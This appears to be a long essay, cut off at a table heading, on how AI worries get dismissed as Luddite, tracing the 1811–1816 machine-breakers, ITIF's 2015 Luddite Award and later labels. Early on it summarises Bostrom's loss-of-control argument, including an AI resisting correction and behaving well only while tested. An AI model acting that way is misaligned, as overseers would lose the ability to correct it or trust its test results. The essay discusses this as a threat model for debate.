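# Why public worry about AI is dismissed by those in power, and how it came to be called Luddite

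## Who is worried, who decides, and who the Luddites were

Polls find that most Americans think artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast. Many of the people who build, fund or govern AI find that worry hard to understand, and put it down to ignorance, nostalgia or panic. They often call it Luddite. In 2026 the technology investor David Friedberg, who advises the White House, called the belief that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea", as NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) reported. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and their aims differed a good deal from what the word now suggests.

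### What people are worried about

People who tell a pollster that they worry about AI may mean different things. Some fear for their jobs because they expect software to do their work more cheaply, or employers to use it as a reason to cut pay. Others worry about harms that existing systems already cause, such as fraud with cloned voices or an arrest after a faulty face match. Still others fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

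Either of these worries could prove right without the other. Perfectly obedient machines could still put millions out of work, and developers could lose control of AI in a year of full employment. Friedberg was talking about jobs, so even if the employment figures prove him right, they won't show whether developers can control what they build.

Loss of control is the worry that newcomers tend to find strangest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known long treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In plain steps, the argument goes like this:

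1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and they may succeed.
2. Nobody writes the aims of such a system into it line by line. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, and they cannot reliably read from those numbers what it will pursue in situations that training did not cover.
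3. A finished system may therefore pursue something close to what its makers intended, and yet different.
4. Almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, has money and computing power, and keeps its aim unchanged. A capable system with a slightly wrong aim would tend to resist correction, with no hatred of people involved.
5. If the system is better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and programming, they may notice too late, or notice and be unable to stop it.

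The outcome could be human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Writers on the subject call the risk of either an existential risk.

A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Some researchers doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence. Others accept that they might but reject step four, because a system trained to be helpful may never form stable aims of its own. Others expect the early failures to be small and visible, so that engineers can fix them as they did with aircraft. Those who accept the argument answer that a system able to recognise a test might behave well until the test is over, so engineers would not see those early failures.

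### Who can act on the worry

The heads of AI companies decide how large a model to train, how long to test it and whether to release it. Large investors decide whether to pay for the chips and data centres. Legislators can require tests, assign liability or ban a practice, while presidents, ministers and regulators decide how strictly to enforce the law and what the government buys. US states have some of this power too. In June 2026, according to NPR, New York moved closer to a legal pause on new data centres. Everyone else can only vote, choose what to buy and complain.

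Public warnings about loss of control predate the recent polls. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter. Its signatories were AI researchers and public figures, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked for more research on keeping AI reliable and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to stop work on it. In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute published a second letter, whose signatories asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They raised propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control together, within a few lines.

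Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who are in a position to slow AI down, all signed it. So the worried and the powerful have never been clearly separate groups.

### What the Luddites broke, and what they left alone

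The Luddite movement began among the framework knitters, or stockingers, of Nottinghamshire. They made stockings on a frame, a hand-driven knitting machine that William Lee had invented in 1589. Edler's *Luddites and Luddism* gives its speed as 600 stitches a minute, compared with about 100 for a hand-knitter. The knitters became famous for hating machines, but they had spent their working lives using one, which they usually rented from the hosiers, the merchants who employed them.

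The Luddites objected to how some hosiers were using machinery. In *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), a collection of the movement's letters and proclamations, the English professor Kevin Binfield lists two main grievances. The first was the wide frames, which made broad cloth that was cut and sewn into cheap stockings with seams. The second was the "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Both drove down pay, and the shoddy goods hurt the trade's reputation.

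In February 1811 knitters at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, broke into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of the frames, disabling the frames without wrecking them. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches and would return them if the hosiers paid fair prices in cash, hired apprenticed men and gave up the cut-ups. The hosiers refused. On 11 March a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham market place to complain. The magistrates dispersed them, and that night some of the knitters smashed about sixty frames at Arnold. A public meeting on 26 March condemned the attacks but also resolved to restore piece rates to their old level, which quietened the district for a time.

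The attacks resumed in the autumn because trade was bad and there were more wide frames. On 10 November a band stormed the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died of a gunshot, but the rest got in and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, leaving the standard frames untouched. Later bands also broke standard frames where the owner paid below the rate or put women to work on them. The knitters cared about the pay and who was doing the work more than the age of the machine, and some of the people they wanted to keep out were women who needed wages too.

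In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the machines themselves were the threat. The most active Luddites there were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill, which raised the surface, had been illegal since the sixteenth century, and the newer shearing frame did the trimming. Together, the two machines made most of a cropper's skill unnecessary, although Binfield adds that the frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked factories with steam-powered looms, often during food riots, and coal miners and other workers outside the textile trades joined in.

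### The law and the hangings

Parliament responded to the Luddites with a bill to make machine-breaking punishable by death. When the House of Commons debated it for the last time on 20 February 1812, a member named Hutchinson said he would be the last man to defend the outrages but did not believe the measure would stop them, according to Hansard. A week later the poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, as History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech* recounts. The bill became law on 20 March.

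The UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* imposed the death penalty for wilfully breaking a stocking or lace frame, cutting the goods on it, or forcing a way into a building with intent to do either. The previous maximum had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Anyone who kept somebody else's frame at home, as most knitters did, had twenty-four hours to tell the owner of any damage and forty-eight to go before a magistrate, or face a fine and prison. The Act was due to expire in March 1814. It covered only the knitting and lace trades and the mills that supplied them, so it did not apply to the croppers' shearing frames. Judges preferred to use older statutes and seem to have sent nobody to the gallows under this one.

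The worst violence came in Yorkshire that spring. On the night of 12 April Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers were waiting, and two of the attackers died. A group of croppers led by George Mellor then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. A special court sat at York Castle in January 1813, and the *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* covers the trials of sixty-four people. Luddite Bicentenary's *8th January 1813* (2013) records that Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith were hanged that day for Horsfall's murder. Fourteen more men were hanged on 16 January, most of them, according to Executed Today's *1813*, for the attack on Rawfolds. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* gives the same total of seventeen and adds that the court sent others to the colonies.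 At Lancaster, by contrast, dozens of accused Luddites had been acquitted the year before.

### Why they did it

Historians mostly agree that the Luddites did not oppose machinery in general, but they disagree about which of their motives came first. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) describes the Midlands attacks as "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, and the knitters were scattered across dozens of villages and had no strike fund. Breaking a frame ensured that nobody could work it at a lower rate during the dispute. Hobsbawm grants that other workers, above all the croppers, did fight machines because they saved labour. But he found little trouble in trades where new equipment did workers no harm. Printers accepted power presses after 1815, and coalminers accepted blasting. This comparison is the best evidence that workers turned violent because they feared losing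 their living, not because the machines were new.

Binfield gives machinery even less weight. War had closed foreign markets, harvests had failed and bread was expensive, and in his account the frames were just the nearest target. He notes that the attacks faded when the government lifted its trade restrictions, food prices fell and some employers made concessions on wages. The point is fair but limited, because the government had by then also sent large numbers of spies and soldiers into the districts. Hobsbawm puts the number of troops at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808.

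Binfield attributes Luddism to hunger, but E. P. Thompson saw it as political. Parliament was dismantling the old laws that protected the trades, and in 1809 it repealed the ban on unapprenticed labour in the woollen industry. Thompson, whom Griffin quotes, called Luddism a "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation". Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, makes a similar argument. He told NPR that the workers hated the way owners used the machinery, which broke the customs that had governed their work. Merchant calls himself a Luddite, so he has a stake in the matter. Unlike the others, Kirkpatrick Sale saw the Luddites as resisters of technology in general, and he admired them for it in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995). Binfield recommends the book only "cautiously", and the untouched frames at Bulwell are evidence against its thesis.

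Whether the Luddites were right about economics is a separate question, and their contemporaries disagreed about it. William Cobbett, the leading radical journalist of the day, had little sympathy for the mill owners, but he told the Luddites in 1816 that there could be no solid case against machinery, because employers would spend the saved wages elsewhere. By 1831 he had changed his mind about threshing machines. According to Hobsbawm, David Ricardo, the foremost economist of the period, thought the workers' hostility was well founded. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), concluded that most people were slightly better off materially in 1840 than their forerunners had been fifty years earlier, but had experienced the improvement as a catastrophe, with more insecurity and harder work. Hand-loom weavers ended up on the edge of starvation despite the average gain.

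Hobsbawm argues that the public overwhelmingly sympathized with the machine-breakers, that even many small masters disliked the new machines, and that the manufacturers who introduced them got their way because the state backed them. He notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite. This is weaker evidence of sympathy than he suggests, because informing was dangerous. A proclamation of December 1811, now in the National Archives, threatens death to anyone who talks to the authorities about frame-breaking. The resolutions against power looms that merchants and manufacturers passed in Rossendale, Lancashire, are better evidence, since nobody had yet smashed any looms there.

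### How a name became an insult

The workers took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who supposedly smashed his master's frame near Leicester in 1779 but probably never existed. Threatening letters across the textile districts carried the signature "General Ludd" or "King Ludd", an invented leader whom nobody could arrest. *Luddite* (2025), an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, finds "Luddites" in *The Times* by 30 January 1812 and "Luddism" in a Hull newspaper that September.

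Merchant believes the insult is as old as the trials. He told NPR that prosecutors portrayed the Luddites as misguided vandals, and that business interests found this portrayal useful from then on. The contempt may well be that old, but the word took much longer to become a general insult. For more than a century it was rare and meant the machine-breakers themselves. The earliest broader use that the Wordorigins entry gives is from the *Houston Chronicle* of February 1947, where a columnist denied wanting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy". Twelve years later, in his lecture on "The Two Cultures", the novelist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals natural Luddites. Edler credits the lecture with reviving the term, but Snow probably spread a usage that already existed. Google's count of words in printed books shows a 300-fold rise in the word's use between 1960 and 2000. Those counts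 contain many errors, but errors are unlikely to account for such a large increase.

Historians had helped to spread the dismissive view of the Luddites. In 1952 Hobsbawm complained that an otherwise excellent book of 1950 dismissed Luddism as a "pointless, frenzied" revolt. He traced the habit to nineteenth-century defenders of the factory owners, who thought workers must learn not to resist economic truth, and to later reformers, who thought negotiation worked better than breaking machines. Thompson wrote his book partly to rescue "the Luddite cropper" from what he called "the enormous condescension of posterity". He allowed that the croppers' hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking, but objected to judging people only by whether later events went their way.

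Scholars adopted that view, but it did not change the everyday use of "Luddite." According to The Conversation, the word now often describes someone who cannot work a gadget or refuses one out of ignorance. Smithsonian Magazine cites a blogger who worried about being "a drinking Luddite" because she had not mastered infused spirits.

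## How people who warn about AI came to be called Luddites

By the 1990s, critics of a technology often denied being Luddites before anyone could call them that. In *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), the political theorist Langdon Winner noted that people would say "I'm no Luddite, but" before making even the mildest complaint, as if they first had to prove that they were in favour of progress.

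Winner was responding to reports in *The Wall Street Journal* and elsewhere that a movement of "Neo-Luddites" was forming in the United States. The name covered a loose group of writers and activists, including the farmer and novelist Wendell Berry and Kirkpatrick Sale, an admirer of the original Luddites. They tended to prefer simple tools, organic farming and local economies, and they thought technology was moving the world too fast in the wrong direction. Winner denied that they opposed technology itself. Berry wrote in loving detail about farm implements, and the filmmaker Godfrey Reggio used the latest equipment to make films about the dangers of global industry.

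Winner thought the label served to make critics seem romantic and negative, so that officials could leave them out of policy debates. His example was a panel that President Clinton's advisory council on information infrastructure assembled to consider computers in American schools. Nearly everyone on it was a known enthusiast. The council did not invite prominent sceptics such as Neil Postman of New York University or Larry Cuban of Stanford, and its reports then stressed how unanimous the panellists were.

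Winner's example shows only that the organisers picked a friendly panel. Officials can exclude critics without insulting them, and Winner gives no evidence that anyone called Postman or Cuban a Luddite, or that the label kept either man off the panel.

His remark about the apology has held up better. In a speech in May 2026, Senator Chris Murphy said "I'm not a Luddite", according to Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026). The same month, Fortune (2026) reported on teenagers who refuse to use AI because they think it devalues art, makes people lazy and harms the environment, and defended them, saying these "aren't the complaints of Luddites". The apology puts the critic at a disadvantage, because it accepts that there is a disreputable group of people who object to technology and asks that the critic not be counted among them, all before the critic has said anything about AI.

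### The 2015 Luddite Award

The best-documented case of the label being turned on people who feared a loss of control over AI is a mock prize. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, gave an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst obstruction of new technology. It defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015). On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and opened an online poll to choose the winner:

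- "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking
- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky
- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence-plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for siding with taxi drivers against car-sharing passengers
- the US paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences
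- Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food
- Ohio and other states, for banning red-light cameras

These objections have very little in common. A state that limits plate readers may be worried about privacy, while a paper company that opposes electronic labels presumably wants to go on selling paper. Only the first entry concerns the survival of humanity. The previous year's list, which ITIF published in January 2015, was just as mixed, with the National Rifle Association's opposition to smart guns next to Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, wanted policymakers to "recognize the pattern" in such cases, which he attributed to misunderstood self-interest or misguided ideology. But readers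 have to check that self-interest or ideology really explains a particular objection before they can use the pattern to judge it, and someone's being wrong about red-light cameras is no evidence that worries about AI are wrong.

In its summary of the nominations, ITIF described innovation as the source of higher living standards, better health and a cleaner environment. It said today's Luddites had given up sledgehammers for something "much more powerful: bad ideas", and that a society that listened to them would stagnate. ITIF's report estimated that fully autonomous machines were closer to a century away than a decade, according to Gizmodo Australia, and warned that frightening talk about AI could dry up research funding. If that estimate was right, the alarm would slow useful work at once to protect against something that nobody then in office would live to see.

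In 2015, most full-time AI researchers thought fears about AI were premature, according to a *Washington Post* article that NDTV republished as *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder*. Some compared these fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Daniela Rus, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said the question of runaway machines "rarely comes up".

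In January 2016, ITIF announced that the AI "alarmists" had won its month-long poll with 27 per cent of the vote. The result is weak evidence of public opinion, because anyone who came across the poll could vote and ITIF did not publish the number of votes. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking win*, wrote in *The Independent* that ITIF had not directly named Musk or Hawking as a nominee, but ITIF's announcement of the nominees names both.

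When Atkinson announced the result, he said of Musk and Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," and called them pioneers of science and technology. He granted that hardly anyone was investing as much as Musk in AI research, including research on safety. But he objected to the effect of their words. Remarks like Musk's about "summoning the demon", he said, spooked policymakers and the public and gave "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society.

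By its president's own admission, ITIF had given a Luddite Award to people he did not consider Luddites, because of what others might do after hearing them. But a true warning can frighten investors as much as a false one. If an engineer reports a crack in a bridge, traffic will fall whether or not the crack exists. ITIF's estimate of a century did bear on whether the warning was right and was worth debating, but the name of the prize drew attention to Musk and Hawking instead.

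A year earlier, in 2014, the same prize went to states that had barred Musk's car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*.

### Atkinson's "soft" Luddites

Atkinson told the *Washington Post* reporter that there were two types of Luddite. He described the old-fashioned ones as hand-wringers spooked by anything new. The "soft" Luddites said they embraced technology but wanted it to go slower, with more European-style regulation. He worried more about the soft ones, because their view had become "the elite conventional wisdom in a lot of spaces".

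He counted the filmmaker and activist Astra Taylor among them. Taylor planned to use her iPhone, which had a cracked screen, until it disintegrated because she objected to gadgets designed to go out of date. She also wanted publicly supported media platforms and stronger rules against digital monopolies. Many people who don't think of themselves as hostile to technology would agree with her about the monopolies.

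Atkinson has a point about delay. If regulators hold up a useful drug or a safer car for ten years, the people who die in the meantime are no better off than if someone had banned it. But his definition of a soft Luddite covers nearly everyone who wants any new rule for a technology they otherwise like. It also makes Winner's apology, "I'm no Luddite, but", useless, since a soft Luddite would say the same thing.

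ITIF received about two-thirds of its funding from technology companies, according to NDTV. That is a good reason to check its claims, especially a claim that worry about technology companies' products is irrational, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Dismissing ITIF's argument because of who paid for it would mean judging the argument by who made it, which is what Winner complained of.

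### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Three days after the nominations, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the people behind the campaign for safer AI, answered ITIF in detail. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the field's standard textbook. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published that year's open letters. *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) addressed three claims in the ITIF report.

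They rejected the claim that the campaigners were Luddites, saying that thousands of AI researchers had signed the letters. They added that if Musk and Bill Gates were Luddites, so were Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and control theory who had both warned that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. They also said the campaign did not aim to slow AI research, and pointed to the $10 million Musk had given for work on safety.

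ITIF had also argued that trying to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons would harm AI research and national security. Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans had not stopped either science from flourishing.

Russell and Tegmark's reply was strongest on ITIF's claim that work on long-term safety was unnecessary and might cost the field money. ITIF had declared in its report that it "should not be debatable" that autonomous machines were "a long, long way off". Russell and Tegmark objected that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that researchers' own estimates ranged from never to fairly soon. They argued that the hardest safety problems might take decades to solve, so it made sense to start early even if the machines were decades away. On funding, they answered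 that a visible failure of control, like the 2010 "flash crash" in the stock market, could damage public confidence more than any open letter.

Events soon supported their argument about funding. They noted that investment in AI had reached a record during the two years of alarm, and that it now included a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI, part of it from Musk. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings. But while ITIF had feared that the people raising the alarm would reduce funding for the field, their worry helped lead them to found OpenAI, its best-known company, which released ChatGPT seven years later.

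Other parts of the reply are weaker. The list of famous names shows that a fear of advanced AI needn't come from ignorance or a dislike of machines, but it is also an appeal to authority. The assurance that nobody wanted to slow AI research no longer held by March 2023, when Tegmark's own institute published the pause letter. People who ask for a pause are trying to hold back a new technology, so ITIF's definition fits them.

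ACM Ubiquity questions the definition by asking whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, or of the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, were "all mere Luddites". They did hold technologies back, and hardly anyone now thinks they were irrational to do so. On this view, the honest response to an exaggerated worry is to point out the error in it.

### Manifesto, "doomer" and "decel"

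After ChatGPT's release, the dispute reached a much larger audience, and people used more terms to argue about AI. In a 2023 Stratechery interview, *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the venture capitalist said that people in technology "have a responsibility to explain ourselves" because their work is complicated and hard for outsiders to understand. That October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Its list of enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas and not bad people, includes existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety.

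Like the Luddite Award's list, Andreessen's manifesto groups together people with very different jobs and evidence, such as those who think AI might escape human control and those who moderate abuse on a social network. Andreessen also argues that because AI will save lives, any slowdown will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This argument would matter if it were true, but it depends on the chance that faster development kills more people than it saves. His opponents want to discuss that chance, and he assumes it is negligible.

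Online, supporters of fast development used two newer names. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, and a "decel", short for decelerationist, is someone who wants AI development to slow down. Both are more exact than "Luddite" because the first describes a forecast and the second a policy. A person can hold one view without the other. Someone might want to slow AI down to protect jobs but find talk of extinction absurd, or expect a disaster but oppose a pause because other countries would ignore it. All three words work in much the same way as insults, and they have lasted. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) records that the technology podcast All-In put out an episode in August 2026 with "AI Doomer Trap" in its title.

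### Thiel's Antichrist and Friedberg's predator

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has applied the label to the Antichrist. In September 2025 he began a series of closed lectures on the subject, and recordings leaked. According to Gizmodo, he said the Antichrist would have been a scientist like Dr. Strangelove in earlier centuries. In the twenty-first century, he said, the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger of superintelligence for more than twenty years. Reason (2025) reports that in his second lecture Thiel added Nick Bostrom and accused all three of arguing for world government to stop science.

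A worldwide ban on training powerful AI does raise a real worry, because any authority strong enough to enforce it could abuse its power. Yudkowsky wants such a ban, so he has to answer this objection. But his ban would cover one kind of research and leave the rest of science alone. Thiel must have known something of Yudkowsky's views, since he had once funded him, as Gizmodo pointed out in its headline.

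Bostrom fits the description of a Luddite even less. In a 2015 interview with the *Washington Post*, he said he wished his book had made clear that he supports building superintelligence. He said it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever built it, because it could make it possible to settle other galaxies and upload human minds into computers.

David Friedberg called the fear of job losses a Luddite idea. The comparison has at least some historical basis, since the croppers did lose their work to machines. According to NPR, he added that the idea "is being disproven every single day". That claim can be checked against employment figures, and calling the idea Luddite is not evidence for it.

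Friedberg also told the podcaster Chris Williamson that people worry because "humans are programmed to be that way" (interview transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). In his account, our ancestors were always on the lookout for predators, so people in every age have expected some great threat, from the biblical flood to plague and starvation. This may well be true of human psychology, but it would explain a justified fear just as well as a mistaken one, and watching for predators was useful only because there sometimes was one.

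Newspapers have used the label just as freely. *Perché i nuovi luddisti sbagliano*, a column in the Italian daily Il Tempo, calls opponents of data centres the new Luddites and says they suffer from misoneism, a hatred of anything new. The columnist thinks that opposing data centres means imagining life without mobile phones, messages or digital payments. But people can use a phone and still object to a particular building in a particular town, just as people who drive can object to motorways. The column also says that the original Luddites objected to the machine and not to exploitation, but the knitters who left the standard frames alone at Bulwell plainly distinguished between the two.

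### Where the label is fair

Some people do reject the technology itself, and saying so is not a slur. The clearest example is Kirkpatrick Sale, who smashed a computer with a sledgehammer in front of a New York audience in 1995. Winner, who included Sale in his list two years later, was too generous when he said that the neo-Luddite philosophers had nothing against technology as such.

In June 2026 the programmer Alice Cecile published *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, an open appeal to "AI haters", people who want to boycott AI out of existence or uninvent it. Cecile (2026) calls the urge understandable and says she shares it to some extent, but thinks acting on it cannot work. "Luddite" in its modern sense is a reasonable description of someone who would refuse AI even if it were safe, cheap and fairly shared, and some of these people would accept the label with pride.

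The label is a much poorer fit for the best-known people who warn about loss of control. Russell taught a generation of students how to build AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind today's systems, have publicly warned that those systems could escape human control. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and continued to build AI. Dislike of new technology is a poor explanation for what these people believe, though they could still be wrong, and company heads may have commercial reasons to emphasize how powerful their products are.

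A simple way to tell whether critics oppose AI itself is to ask whether proof that a system is safe would change their minds about it. It would change Russell's, because he has spent years trying to find such a proof.

### People who take the name

While Thiel and Friedberg were using "Luddite" as an insult, others, including Brian Merchant, were adopting it. "The real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people," he told NPR. High-school and college students formed Luddite Clubs to get away from social media and do things together offline. Adam Cooper, a linguist at Northeastern University, says in Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* that the word began as a group's name for itself and later became a name for outsiders. The students are now using it as a name for themselves again.

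The same article reports that *The Wall Street Journal*, one of the papers whose neo-Luddite stories had irritated Winner, declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer". The main event was the Summer of Ludd, a week of free performances, talks and protests in New York. TGCOM24's *Il luddismo è tornato così cool da meritarsi un suo festival* reports that the anonymous organisers handed out more than 15,000 printed guides instead of advertising online. At a mock trial of the technology industry, witnesses accused companies of designing AI tools and social media apps to make people dependent on them. The crowd shouted "Guilty" and stamped on a giant cardboard phone, according to 404 Media. An executioner dressed as a gnome carried a hammer bearing an old Luddite joke about Enoch, who made both the machines and the hammers used to break them.

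The Free Press' *Yes, Phones Are Bad. But Can You Live Without One?* describes the festival's Luddite Conference, where the reporter arrived to find people leaning against a wall, looking at their phones. The people she met agreed that something should be done about technology, but nobody seemed sure what.

Merchant thinks the coverage shows that opinion is shifting. On his podcast, Blood in the Machine, he said the festival had drawn favourable reports from *The Washington Post*, *WIRED* and *The Economist*, and that reporters would have mocked the same activists five or ten years earlier. He is a supporter, so he is likely to notice the kinder articles. Reporters also treat a joke about gnomes more kindly than a demand to close something down.

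*We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay published by Brookings, a well-known Washington think tank, praises the Luddites as skilled workers who refused to let business owners alone decide how new machines would be used. It urges lawmakers to set clear rules on monitoring workers and on where AI may replace human decision-makers, and asks journalists to write "error" instead of the industry's word "hallucination". Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft are among its donors and says that donations do not influence its authors. Technology money has also gone to a think tank that gives out Luddite Awards.

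### Whether the name helps people who fear a loss of control

People worried about jobs or the power of technology companies have good reason to call themselves Luddites. It is hard to insult people with a name they already use for themselves, and the history of the original Luddites supports their choice.

People who fear losing control of AI can agree with some of this. They too want decisions about AI to involve more than a handful of companies. They also need the public to believe, as the Brookings essay argues, that a technology's development can be stopped or redirected, because a warning is pointless if nothing can be done. A pause on new data centres would suit both groups.

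But the two groups fear nearly opposite things. In the Luddite story, the problem is the owner, whose machine does exactly what the owner wants, while in the loss-of-control story the machine does something nobody wants, including its owner. Giving workers a share in the company, or a veto over how it uses AI at work, would help with the first problem but would do nothing about a system that nobody can correct. The Brookings essay uses the words "loss of control" to mean that workers lost control of their tools.

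Many people who call themselves Luddites also doubt that AI is as powerful as its makers claim, while the case for existential risk depends on AI becoming very powerful. According to the notes to Bateman and Merchant (2026), in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers and sees a centuries-old power struggle in which bosses use new tools as leverage, not a technological revolution. Brookings calls safety protocols and risk assessments necessary but says that they "don't touch the core challenge" of who holds power. TGCOM24 reports that the Summer of Ludd deliberately avoided announcements of an imminent apocalypse.

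So the name probably does people with this worry more harm than good. It may win them allies who also want AI to slow down, but it commits them to comparing AI with machines that people always controlled, and it confirms what Thiel says about them. Someone who fears AI and likes technology can expect criticism whatever they call themselves. Cecile, a programmer and transhumanist, hopes technology will extend human abilities but believes AI risks terrible harm to the world. She writes that when she makes that argument, people who don't know her take her for "a booster, a shill, a fascist, a fool".

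## Do past false alarms show that this one is false?

People who call a worry about AI Luddite usually have an argument from history in mind. Written out, it goes like this:

1. People feared earlier technologies, such as electric light and the car.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. The fear of AI is a fear of the same kind.
4. So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

Marc Andreessen used this argument in a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", had set off a moral panic. He also granted, in a passage that the blog bakingpixel (2023) reposted, that many of these had led to bad outcomes. Michael McKenna, a columnist for The Washington Times (2026), lists inventions from farming to computers and says that people worried about every one of them. Unlike Andreessen, he concedes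 no bad outcomes and concludes that each invention made life better for everybody.

Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* lists several old fears from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of alarmed reactions to new inventions. In 1911 a brain specialist argued that cars would give people elongated brains. In 1914 a professor warned that electric light would make people addicted to "night life". In 1927 a teenager who had committed a double murder said that listening to the radio made him "feel queer inside", and people blamed the radio.

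### Why fear might run ahead of danger

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), a book about 600 years of disputes over new technology, the Kenyan-born Harvard professor Calestous Juma offered an explanation for why people keep raising false alarms. He told the interviewer Spooner, in *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, that people oppose a technology because they don't want to lose their income, identity, worldview or power, not because it is new or because they are ignorant.

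Juma summarised some of his cases in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016). Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have weakened the religious leaders. They gave way slowly once print seemed to strengthen their own rule. When Motorola introduced mobile phones in the United States in 1983, people dismissed them as toys for the rich, but in Africa they later served as banks, schools and clinics. Juma found that resistance grows when people expect a few to get the benefits and everyone to bear the risks, or when they expect the risks to come soon and the benefits much later.

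He also thought that people weigh possible losses more heavily than possible gains and forget that inaction is also risky, according to TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies*. This is the strongest form of the argument from history. If people would fear even a harmless technology that threatened their income or standing, their fear is poor evidence that the technology is harmful, and giving in to that fear may deprive them of something valuable.

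Juma expected the effects of AI and a few other new fields to be "qualitatively different" from those of earlier technologies, because machines can now learn some tasks faster than the affected workers can retrain. He did not use his research to dismiss the worry about AI, and he told Spooner that society needs to understand opposition better instead of relying on "a dismissive reference to Luddites".

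Juma's explanation also fits some worried people better than others. A translator who worries about AI may well fear losing her income. But Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton built their careers on AI, and would have had an easier time praising it. The theory can still cover them if their worldview is at stake, but then it also covers nearly anyone who is worried about anything.

### Does the public always fear new technology?

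The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, disputes the first premise. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had presented Americans' worries about AI in 2026 as the usual mixture of curiosity and scepticism about anything new. Krugman replied that Pew's own past surveys, including one from 1999 and another from 2015, showed most Americans welcoming information technology.

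The first seems to be Pew Research Center's *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary*, which came out in January 1999, when 41 per cent of American adults used the internet. In it, 61 per cent of Americans said they liked computers and technology, and only 6 per cent disliked them. Even among people who did not use the internet, 51 per cent liked them. But 54 per cent worried at least somewhat that computers were being used to invade their privacy, and 57 per cent wanted a law against pornography on computer networks. Many people evidently liked the technology and also wanted to regulate it.

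A few months later Pew asked 1,546 people whether various inventions had been changes for the better. The results, in Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters*, support Krugman on computers but not on technology in general:

| Invention | Share calling it a change for the better, 1999 |
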